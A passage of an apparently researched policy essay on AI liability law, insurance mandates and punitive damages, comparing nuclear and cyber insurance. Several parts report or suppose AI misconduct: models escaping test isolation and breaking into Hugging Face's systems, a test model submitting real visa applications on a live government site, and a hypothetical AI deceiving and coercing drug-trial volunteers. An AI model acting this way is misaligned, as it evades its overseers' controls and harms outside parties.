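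The same is true of the best-known accident involving AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the isolation controls in an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face said the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Axios takes the request as a sign of possible scrutiny under consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws.

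The incident is a fairly clear test of a developer's own duty of care, because OpenAI was running the models itself and no customer could share the blame. It also exposed gaps in reporting rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation. Without one, a victim may struggle to find out what precautions the developer skipped.

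The Trump administration has generally favoured existing liability law over new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks take this view. Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to use when agents cause harm, and that few precedents establish how careful developers must be.

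### A shield that starts at 100 deaths

In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) explains that the bill OpenAI backed, SB 3444, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability if their models kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The protection would apply even if the AI helped someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, a developer must have published a safety plan and must not have caused the incident intentionally or recklessly. The bill has no provision for enforcing the plan.

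OpenAI said this approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. It hoped state laws would inform a national framework. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261 instead. SB 3261 would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and would set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would make developers liable for certain harms to children, but for other catastrophes it seems to rely on transparency and leave liability to existing law.

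Lior told Munis that SB 3444 sets the bar "very low", because a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter in the law of highly dangerous activities, and intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. Law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Experts thought the bill was unlikely to pass. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* on a draft federal law later listed a different Illinois measure, SB 315, among the leading state laws on advanced AI safety.

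SB 3444 would reduce a developer's liability to zero once an accident does enough damage, whereas an ordinary cap only stops liability from growing. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of an accident that does $900 million of damage. If the developer would have to pay for all of it, its expected liability is $9 million. If the accident would do $2 billion of damage instead, the expected harm rises to $20 million, but the developer's expected liability drops to zero. Few companies would deliberately make a disaster worse, since they would still lose customers and reputation. But a safeguard that reduced the damage from $2 billion to $900 million would make the developer liable for an accident it otherwise wouldn't have to pay for.

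The exception for recklessness limits this effect, because a developer that took no precautions would probably lose its protection. In the earlier model of care, a developer that could pay for a $100 billion accident spent $2.3 billion on precautions, leaving a 1% risk. If courts considered spending less than $0.5 billion reckless, the developer would spend $0.5 billion under SB 3444. The risk would then be about 6%, and the expected harm would be about $6 billion instead of $1 billion.

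The bill's shield would reduce deterrence most at the richest companies. A developer worth $6 billion has at most $6 billion to lose from a $1 trillion accident, with or without the bill. A developer worth $1.5 trillion could lose the whole $1 trillion in damages without the bill, but with it would lose only what customers and investors withdrew.

Supporters of a cap could reply that no company can pay for the worst catastrophes anyway, and that governments have protected makers of other useful products, such as vaccines. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) observes that public programmes compensate people injured by vaccines when private markets leave gaps, but questions whether governments should underwrite private technology that doesn't clearly provide a public good. A public fund would help victims, but it would give developers no reason to be careful unless they paid into it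 according to their risk.

The RISE Act, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Senate, would limit liability by type of user instead of size of harm. It would give developers immunity for some errors that occur when professionals such as doctors use AI in their work, but not for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to avoid creating "open-ended liability" for AI, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A Senate discussion draft from the same month, the Trump America AI Act, would instead impose a duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

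### Bills that would make it easier to sue

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill introduced by U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. A victim could win by proving that the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system or warning about its dangers, or that the system failed to meet an express promise. A victim could also win by proving that the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous, even if the developer had taken all possible care. Developers would find it harder to excuse harm by saying that the system's behavior surprised them, because the bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a system's design. They could not use contracts to escape these duties.

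This still requires proof of a defect or a broken duty, which may be hard for someone who can't see how the developer trained the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, the model bill mentioned earlier, would remove that requirement for catastrophes by making a developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. Victims could add up the harm over 12 months to reach these thresholds. The bill would apply to companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a single training run, though each state could adjust that figure.

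SB 3444 and the Future of Life Institute's bill change the law at almost the same threshold but in opposite directions. The table shows what a developer with $100 billion would pay for property damage of different sizes. "Careless" here means negligent but not reckless.

| Damage | Careless, negligence law | Careless, SB 3444 | Careful, negligence law | Careful, Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
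| $0.9bn | $0.9bn | $0.9bn | 0 | 0 |
| $2bn | $2bn | 0 | 0 | $2bn |
| $50bn | $50bn | 0 | 0 | $50bn |
| $1tn | $100bn | 0 | 0 | $100bn |

Two more proposals appeared in Congress in autumn 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters argued that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties, who have no contract to protect them, to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

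From December 2026, a revised EU product liability directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. Tran describes it as part of a wider move to help victims who can't get the evidence they need, for example through presumptions that a company has to rebut. The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but never adopted it.

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source development and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The concern about open source applies to the Future of Life Institute's bill. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, would be strictly liable for any foreseeable catastrophe involving the model over the next five years,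 even though it could not withdraw the model if it discovered a danger.

### What happens when the developer can't pay

In the table, strict liability makes the careful developer pay only $100 billion for a $1 trillion accident, because that is all it has. Broader liability makes a developer more likely to lose everything, but doesn't increase the most it can lose.

The model of care shows how much this can achieve. The firm in the earlier example has $20 billion and might cause a $100 billion accident. If victims had only an even chance of winning, the firm would expect an accident to cost it $10 billion, so it would spend nothing on care and leave a risk of 10%. A law that made victims certain to win would double that expected cost, and the firm would then spend $0.69 billion on care, halving the risk to 5%. Reducing the risk further would take a richer firm, or someone else who would pay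 the rest of the damages and insist on precautions.

Neither the AI LEAD Act nor the Future of Life Institute's bill requires developers to carry insurance or prove that they could pay. The EU directive doesn't make insurance compulsory either. The omission is odd in the Future of Life Institute's bill, because its own summary warns of harm on a scale that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb". It matters most for smaller companies that can train models about as dangerous as those of larger companies.

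Both bills are meant to make additional parties pay. Under the AI LEAD Act, victims could claim the full amount from the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system or provides it to others, if the developer is insolvent or they can't otherwise hold it responsible. If a developer with $10 billion supplied a faulty agent to a bank with $200 billion, and the agent did $50 billion of damage, the victims could collect all $50 billion from the bank. Banks would therefore have a reason to ask about a developer's finances and safety before buying its products, much as lenders do.

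Making the deployer liable as well helps only if the deployer is richer than the developer. A small business that uses an AI agent might have far less money to contribute. In the Hugging Face incident, the developer was also the deployer, so such a rule would not have made anyone else liable. The same would be true of an accident during training or testing, before a model has any customers.

The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts independent deployers but can hold more than one developer liable for the same harm. If one company built a model and another trained it further, and both met the bill's size threshold, victims could collect the full damages from either. If the second company were too poor to pay, victims could then collect from a richer company that built the original model. The richer company would also have reason to be careful about who gets its model.

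The bill leaves the company's passive investors with limited liability. It covers a parent company only if the parent exercises day-to-day managerial authority over the AI work. That condition resembles the rule in *Bestfoods*, after which parent companies' plants polluted more. A parent that expected liability could avoid it by leaving the management to others, while still owning the subsidiary and taking its profits.

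The threat of criminal liability, as in the bill by Hawley and Murphy, doesn't depend on the company's assets, because an executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. However, a life sentence is the same punishment whether an accident causes $100 billion or $1 trillion in damage. Prosecutors would also have to connect the executive to something that an AI agent did without instructions.

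Direct safety rules don't depend on the developer's ability to pay for harm. The federal draft that Trahan's office explains would preserve product liability claims and require large developers to hire licensed outside organizations to assess their protection against catastrophic risks. An assessor who knew what to look for could find, before an accident, that a company with $20 billion was taking too little care, but a regulator would still have to act on the finding.

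### Leniency for companies that report

Liability can discourage a company from disclosing its mistakes, because a report may become evidence in a lawsuit. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by warning that it would not tolerate delays in reporting such incidents.

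On 12 November, the task force discussed gentler approaches that would let banks, energy companies and emergency services report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). EconoTimes's summary of the original Reuters report describes these as possible approaches, not an adopted rule or a new legal protection. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's website, goes further, claiming that officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. The Reuters account is safer to rely on. It concerns operators of critical infrastructure, who are potential victims of attacks by AI agents, more than developers.

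Even the broader version would restrict only regulators and leave victims free to sue. That seems a reasonable trade if it produces more reports. Developers that underestimate the danger might also correct their beliefs after reading about other companies' accidents. If the protection also covered victims' claims, it would become another liability shield, and a developer could avoid paying for a disaster by reporting it promptly.

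### Agents with no money of their own

An AI agent has no legal assets with which to compensate victims, so they have to seek compensation from a person or company behind it. The AI LEAD Act would make this explicit by treating the agent as a product. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, an AI model is not a legal person and cannot own property, make contracts or be a party to a lawsuit. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

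Some people might prefer to make the agent a legal person, as companies are. Victims would then have a definite defendant, and courts would not have to work out which of several humans was at fault. But if the agent's liability replaced its developer's, the agent could be judgment-proof too. The legal scholar Mitja Kovač refers to this worry in the title of his 2020 book, *Judgement-Proof Robots and Artificial Intelligence*.

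Suppose a developer gives an agent $1 million and owes nothing more if the agent causes harm. The agent can take a task with a 95% chance of earning $100,000 and a 5% chance of doing $50 million of damage. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, it would expect to lose about $2.4 million and would forbid the task. With its loss limited to the agent's $1 million, it expects to gain $45,000. The developer could repeat this with thousands of agents, each holding a small sum.

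Companies can already do something similar with subsidiaries, and evidence from oil wells and chemical plants suggests that some would. Agents might be easier to use this way than subsidiaries because a developer can copy them cheaply and put them to work at once. Requiring each agent to hold more money or insurance would raise the minimum available to victims, but a regulator would have to guess how much damage an agent could do. Legal personality would be much less dangerous if the developer remained liable for whatever the agent couldn't pay, because the agent's money would then add to what victims could collect.

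The hardest case is an agent with no identifiable owner. Someone might download a published model, run it anonymously as an agent and disappear. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the original developer would be liable for a foreseeable catastrophe within five years of publication. After that, the special rule for published models would no longer apply, and victims might have nobody to sue who could pay.

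Denying AI systems any property has a drawback too, because it would weaken Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, described earlier, to make AIs cautious. The proposal relies on paying AIs for cooperation, so that they have something to lose by rebelling. A developer could still set money aside and spend it as the AI wished, but an AI that could not own property or make contracts could not enforce that promise.

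## The record of insurance as a safety regulator: nuclear power and cybersecurity

An insurer can pay for damage that a company can't afford, and it can insist on precautions first. Lawmakers can involve insurers through an insurance mandate, which requires a company to hold a stated amount of liability cover in order to operate. Whether a mandate makes a company safer depends mainly on how closely the premium follows the risk.

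### Paying for an accident in advance

The firm in the earlier model of care has $20 billion and might cause a $100 billion accident. Without insurance, it spends $0.69 billion on care and leaves a 5% risk. Suppose the law makes it insure the full $100 billion, and the insurer can see how careful it is and charges exactly the expected damages. The premium would be $10 billion if the firm took no precautions. Care now lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected harm, so the firm spends $2.30 billion on care, pays a premium of $1 billion and leaves a 1% risk. A firm rich enough to pay for the whole accident would do the same. Trout describes such premiums as drawing the expected losses forward. Because the firm pays them while it is still solvent, the cap on its losses no longer affects how much it spends on care.

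The firm would never buy this policy by choice. With insurance, it spends $3.30 billion on care and the premium. Without it, the firm expects to bear only $1.69 billion, because the victims absorb most of the loss. Sinn's buyer with $100,000 turned down fairly priced cover for the same reason. The Institute for Law & AI points out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, that a mandate also needs liability behind it. An insurer that will never have to pay a claim has no reason to care how its customer behaves.

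Now suppose the insurer charges the same premium whatever the firm does. An accident costs the firm nothing and taking care doesn't lower its premium, so it spends nothing on care and the risk rises to 10%, twice what it would be without insurance. A flat premium can still discourage the firm from starting the activity. An insurer that expected no precautions would have to charge at least $10 billion, and the firm would drop any project worth less than that.

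Real premiums fall in between. The table shows what the firm does if taking care cuts expected harm by a dollar but lowers the premium by only part of a dollar.

| Premium saved per dollar of harm prevented | Spending on care ($bn) | Risk of accident | Expected harm ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 20 cents | 0.69 | 5% | 5 |
| 50 cents | 1.61 | 2% | 2 |
| 100 cents | 2.30 | 1% | 1 |

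Insurance therefore makes this firm safer only if the premium passes on more than 20 cents per dollar. It makes a firm with $100 billion and an accurate view of the risk less safe if the premium passes on anything less than the full dollar. Trout's "net regulatory effect" is the reduction in harm from insurers' safety efforts minus the moral hazard that cover creates. It can be positive only if something was distorting the firm's choices before it was insured, such as a floor on its losses or overconfidence. The rich firm that mistook a 10% risk for a 1% risk spent nothing on care, but it would spend $1.61 billion if a better-informed insurer passed on 50 cents per dollar.

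Smaller policies create less moral hazard but also do less good. If the $20 billion firm holds only $10 billion of cover at a flat premium, an accident would still wipe out its $20 billion, so it is as careful as before. If the premium follows the risk perfectly, the firm behaves as though it had $30 billion, and the risk falls from 5% to 3.3%. But the insurer's loss is also capped, at $10 billion, so it would charge no more if the accident could do $1 trillion of damage.

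Insurers can influence their customers through more than price. They can inspect a site, refuse cover or make it depend on specific precautions, require the customer to pay the first part of any loss (a deductible), and reject claims from customers who broke the terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety agency did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. In a study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. Trout also finds that insurance has sometimes made small, frequent pollution releases worse, but seems to have reduced catastrophic ones such as oil spills.

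### How American nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power is the usual example of insurers regulating a dangerous industry well. In the 1950s, electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable cover for a large accident, and insurers would not offer it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made cover compulsory and capped liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current layers of cover.

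| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers, under a policy for each site | $500 million |
| Second | Owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158 million per reactor | about $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | about $0.75 billion |
| Beyond the cap of about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | no fixed amount |

The owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full sum could take over six years. In return for the cap, they accept all liability for harm to the public and give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

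Only the first layer has a premium that varies with safety. According to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, the average site paid about $1.5 million for this layer in 2025. The second layer charges every reactor the same amount, wherever the accident happened and whatever the reactor's safety record. After a meltdown, the owner pays $158 million into the pool for each reactor.

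In principle, this arrangement gives owners a strong reason to watch each other. But Trout notes that although Congress added the shared layer in 1975, the owners set up no effective body to police themselves until after one of their reactors partly melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979.

That accident is still the largest test of the system. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has exhausted the first layer, so nobody knows how well the other layers would work.

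### The cap as a subsidy

Critics call the cap a subsidy because owners don't pay to insure the damage above it. Its value depends on how often very large accidents happen. The 2011 Fukushima disaster did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. If one American reactor did $90 billion of damage, about $74 billion would be above the cap. The table gives a rough estimate of the cost of insuring that $74 billion at different accident rates, before an insurer's expenses and profit.

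| One such accident in | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 reactor-years | $7.4 million |
| 100,000 reactor-years | $740,000 |
| 1,000,000 reactor-years | $74,000 |

For comparison, a site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for the first layer. The subsidy could therefore be several times the present premium or almost nothing, and there have been too few accidents to settle which. (Fukushima involved three reactors. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar American accident would have a higher cap, of $47.8 billion.)

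The cap accounts for only part of the gap in incentives. With the surcharge, the owner of the failed reactor would pay $166 million into the pool, or less than 0.2% of the $90 billion. Doubling every owner's contribution would compensate victims better, but the owner at fault would still pay under 0.4%. The owner's main losses would be the reactor itself and the cost of cleaning up the site.

Defenders of the act reply that it guarantees victims a source of money, perhaps sooner than ordinary lawsuits would. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that bankruptcy caps liability anyway. A legal cap set well above what a company could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would then make more money available to victims than unlimited liability does. This argument is good for a company that owns little besides one reactor, but weaker for a large utility that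 could pay far more than its share of the pool.

The cap is also much lower for small reactors. Those that generate less than 100 megawatts are not part of the second layer and need at most $74 million of private cover. Their liability is capped at $560 million, and the federal government pays the part of this that insurance doesn't cover.

### Who made reactors safer?

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer. Trout reports that the pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and gives each plant an engineering rating that can add a surcharge to its premium. The ratings tend to match the NRC's reports and a safety index that the industry mostly keeps private. This suggests that the insurers can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones, though some of their information may come from the other inspectors.

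Insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, so their premiums may overstate the risk they expected, and the 1981 study came two years after the Three Mile Island accident.

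An insurer can measure a risk without reducing it. American Nuclear Insurers already covered reactor operators when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Its premiums seem too small to influence many decisions, because even a surcharge that doubled the average premium would cost a site only $1.5 million a year. If the insurers improved safety, they probably did so more through inspections and advice than through premiums.

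The largest changes came after 1979. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, shares good practice and gives operators report cards. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but insurance also gives operators a reason to comply. The NRC requires each site to hold at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders), sells this cover. It insures only INPO members, so an operator can't easily ignore INPO and stay in business. INPO's inspections also affect the premiums it charges.

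The regulator's power also matters. INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by sharing warnings the utility had not acted on with its board and the NRC, which can revoke a plant's licence. Trout cites scholars who think the constant threat of stricter regulation keeps the industry's self-regulation working.

The NRC also runs a large safety programme. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the NRC, describes risk models that cover all 94 operating reactors. NRC inspectors recorded 422 findings in 2019, more than 99% of them of very low significance. The NRC also tracks events that could have led to core damage. Over the ten years to 2020, six of its eight categories of such events became less frequent and the other two stayed level. These results come from the regulator's assessment of the industry it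 regulates, and they begin decades after INPO's founding, so they can't show which overseer deserves the credit. There is also no comparison group, because no group of American reactors went without one of these overseers.

Most plausibly, insurance helped by making INPO membership hard to avoid, while INPO and the NRC did most of the safety regulation. The NRC's role may change. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page proposal that may be the agency's most consequential change to reactor licensing in a generation.

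### What cyber insurers did

Insurance against hacking grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when someone stole their personal data. Victims began to sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs. By 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that insurers would use claims to learn which precautions worked and reward customers who took them, as fire insurers had done with sprinklers.

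Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that this never happened. Most insurers sent customers long questionnaires instead of testing their systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers learned so little from the answers that most based their premiums on a company's revenue and industry. In terms of the earlier table, these premiums passed on close to 0 cents per dollar.

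Competition made this harder to fix. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe pressure from brokers and clients to keep the checks light. An insurer that asked for a proper inspection risked losing the customer to one that didn't.

Insurers also had trouble learning from their own claims. They often supply the lawyers who oversee investigations of attacks, and these lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, since victims could use the record in court. This reduces what the insurer pays but does nothing to prevent the next attack. Trout considers such legal manoeuvring the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and favours clear, strict liability partly because that allows less of it.

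In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised cyber insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff see this as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames side effects of the COVID-19 pandemic, such as the sudden move to working from home, but the pandemic can't explain why claims had already risen in 2019.

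Trout argues more persuasively that cyber insurers price the market as a whole fairly well. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. But an insurer can make money without making anyone safer, since doubling premiums halves the ratio if claims stay the same.

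There are some signs of better practice. Many insurers now refuse to cover companies that don't use multi-factor authentication, and a few that write large policies have invested in modelling attacks and helping customers prevent them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard, which is plausible, though companies had other reasons to adopt it. A required safeguard also helps only if someone checks that it works. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify whether safeguards work.

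Schwarcz and Wolff explain in two essays why the net regulatory effect of insurance was probably small, but they don't measure it, because they don't compare attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured ones. They conclude that governments should require AI companies to report harms and undergo audits instead of waiting for insurers to demand it.

### When insurers make customers safer

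Trout uses these cases and others to work out when insurers are likely to reduce harm. Trout works for a company that a post for LawAI lists among several start-ups selling AI insurance. The company did not fund the research but would benefit if governments accepted the argument.

Insurers put more effort into a few large companies than into thousands of small ones, because each inspection of a large company protects more of the insurer's money. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

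How well insurers regulate safety also depends on the type of risk. When losses are small and frequent, an insurer entering a new market can sell limited policies and wait for data. It can't wait for data on catastrophes, so it must either study their causes in advance or stay out. Insurers also do better when the law and the technology change slowly, when harm shows up soon after the mistake, and when nobody causes the harm on purpose. Ransomware cover, for instance, may encourage attackers to demand more.

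Trout finds that mutuals and specialist insurers do best and public compensation funds do worst. A mutual's customers own it, so they benefit directly when losses fall. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a public compensation fund, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. As with the flat premium in the earlier example, a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

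A market with only one or two insurers can also help, because a competitor can't use their safety research to win over their customers. But in negligence cases, courts often judge a company by what the rest of its industry does. A sole insurer could therefore have a reason to keep the whole industry's standards low, since higher standards would expose its customers to more claims.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Schwarcz also wrote the essays on cyber insurance. They documented insurers that underpriced risk to win business or helped customers avoid liability without reducing harm. They also argued that a deductible isn't a way for insurance to encourage care, because it is the part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. Trout accepts many of their examples, and they accept that specialist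 insurers can be effective. The two sides disagree mostly about how often the right conditions occur and whether a government can create them.

Nuclear power meets nearly all of the conditions at once, so it is weak evidence for any single one. Its insurers have few customers, its technology changes slowly, and it has a specialist insurer with a monopoly, a mutual insurer and a powerful regulator. Nobody can tell from nuclear power alone which of these conditions an AI insurer could do without.

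### Which case AI resembles

| | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs cover | Owners of 94 operating reactors | Companies in every industry | A few leading developers and a great many users |
| Loss data | Few accidents, detailed risk models | Many incidents, often unreported | No catastrophe yet, smaller incidents often unreported |
| Speed of change | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
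| Attackers | Mainly accidents | Behind almost every incident | Both accidents and attacks |
| Worst loss | Over $90 billion (Fukushima) | $1.1 trillion over five years (Lloyd's scenario for the US) | $1 trillion to $5 trillion in the earlier examples |

The best reason to expect AI insurance to work as it does in nuclear power is the small number of leading developers. An insurer could afford to keep specialists at each of them. The many businesses that only use AI are much more like the customers of cyber insurers. CSIS notes that insurers can't see which models these businesses run or whether the safeguards they report exist.

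Insurers have less data for estimating losses from AI than for nuclear power or cybersecurity. Nuclear accidents have been rare, but engineers can trace how a pump or valve failure would lead to a meltdown. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how an AI system might cause a disaster. Terrorism insurance shows that insurers can also overlook a serious risk. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of a given amount of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport then rose more than 275-fold. Insurers are less likely to overlook AI, since people already discuss its dangers widely, but they may still misjudge how a disaster would happen.

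In its speed of change, AI is much closer to cybersecurity than to nuclear power. A nuclear inspector can return to the same reactor for decades, but an AI developer may replace its leading model within months. An insurer that has learned what makes one model safe might have to start again with the next.

AI risk falls between nuclear and cyber risk because it involves both accidents and attackers. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that the potential for accidental harm could in theory make AI's risks easier to predict, but they expect rapid development to cancel this advantage except in narrow uses such as self-driving cars, where crashes are frequent and hard to hide. People who want to misuse a model will also look for weaknesses that the insurer's checks missed.

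The worst AI losses would be far larger than those from a nuclear accident, and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once, as a flaw in Windows could. Many cyber insurers exclude state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure because of this danger. Nuclear insurers cover at most $500 million per site, which American Nuclear Insurers describes as a lifetime limit. Private insurers have not agreed to cover a loss anywhere near $1 trillion in either industry.

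AI therefore resembles nuclear power in its industry structure and cybersecurity in its technology. The technology probably matters more for pricing, because insurers can charge careful developers less only if they can measure care. Trout replies that even a crude premium, based on the size of a developer's operations, would make the developer pay for expanding. Like the flat premium in the model, this could stop some projects that aren't worth their risk without making the remaining ones safer.

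Insurers could still make AI developers more careful by inspecting them and setting conditions for cover. Nuclear operators had to take such demands seriously because they needed the insurance to operate and a regulator could close their plants. American AI developers can currently operate without catastrophe insurance or a federal licence, so they could turn down an insurer that asked for too much.

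## Proposals to make AI developers carry catastrophic risk

A law could require AI developers to buy insurance, so that they couldn't turn down an insurer that asked for too much. But private insurers can't pay for the largest disasters, so several scholars have looked for other ways to make developers bear that part of the risk.

Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion in damages. Each year, its systems have a 1% chance of causing an incident that does $100 million of damage and a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion. The developer could pay for the incident in full. The risk of catastrophe adds $1 billion a year to expected harm, and nearly all of this is uninsurable, meaning that it comes from damage too large for any firm or private insurer to compensate. Because the developer can lose only $50 billion, the risk of catastrophe costs it $5 million a year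 on average. A successful proposal would bring that cost much closer to $1 billion.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

A company with $50 billion cannot pay $10 trillion in damages, so Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk earlier, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. Courts can already award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation for the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil argues that courts should award them when an accident suggests that the AI system could easily have done something far worse.

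Weil gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. When it struggles to find volunteers, it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is $2 billion of expected harm. The court therefore awards each of the 100 people $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

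This calculation makes the award large enough only if a near miss was certain to happen. The developer with $50 billion has an incident about once a century, so a $1 billion punitive award would cost it $10 million a year on average. The award would have to be $100 billion for the developer to expect to pay $1 billion a year.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula that can produce this larger figure:

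S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

Here S is the plaintiff's punitive award, N is the expected uninsurable harm, CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. If one plaintiff suffered all the incident's damage, CP/CT is $100 million divided by $1 million, or 100, and the award is $100 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done. The ratio would then be 1 and the award $1 billion, a hundred times too small.

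EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure over all the compensable harms, so plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely tied to the risk of catastrophe receive more of the money.

The rarer near misses are, the larger each award has to be:

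| Chance of a near miss each year | Punitive damages needed per near miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | $2 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion |

In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, half of Trout's estimate. With that limit, an insurer could cover the whole award only if near misses happened at least about once every ten years.

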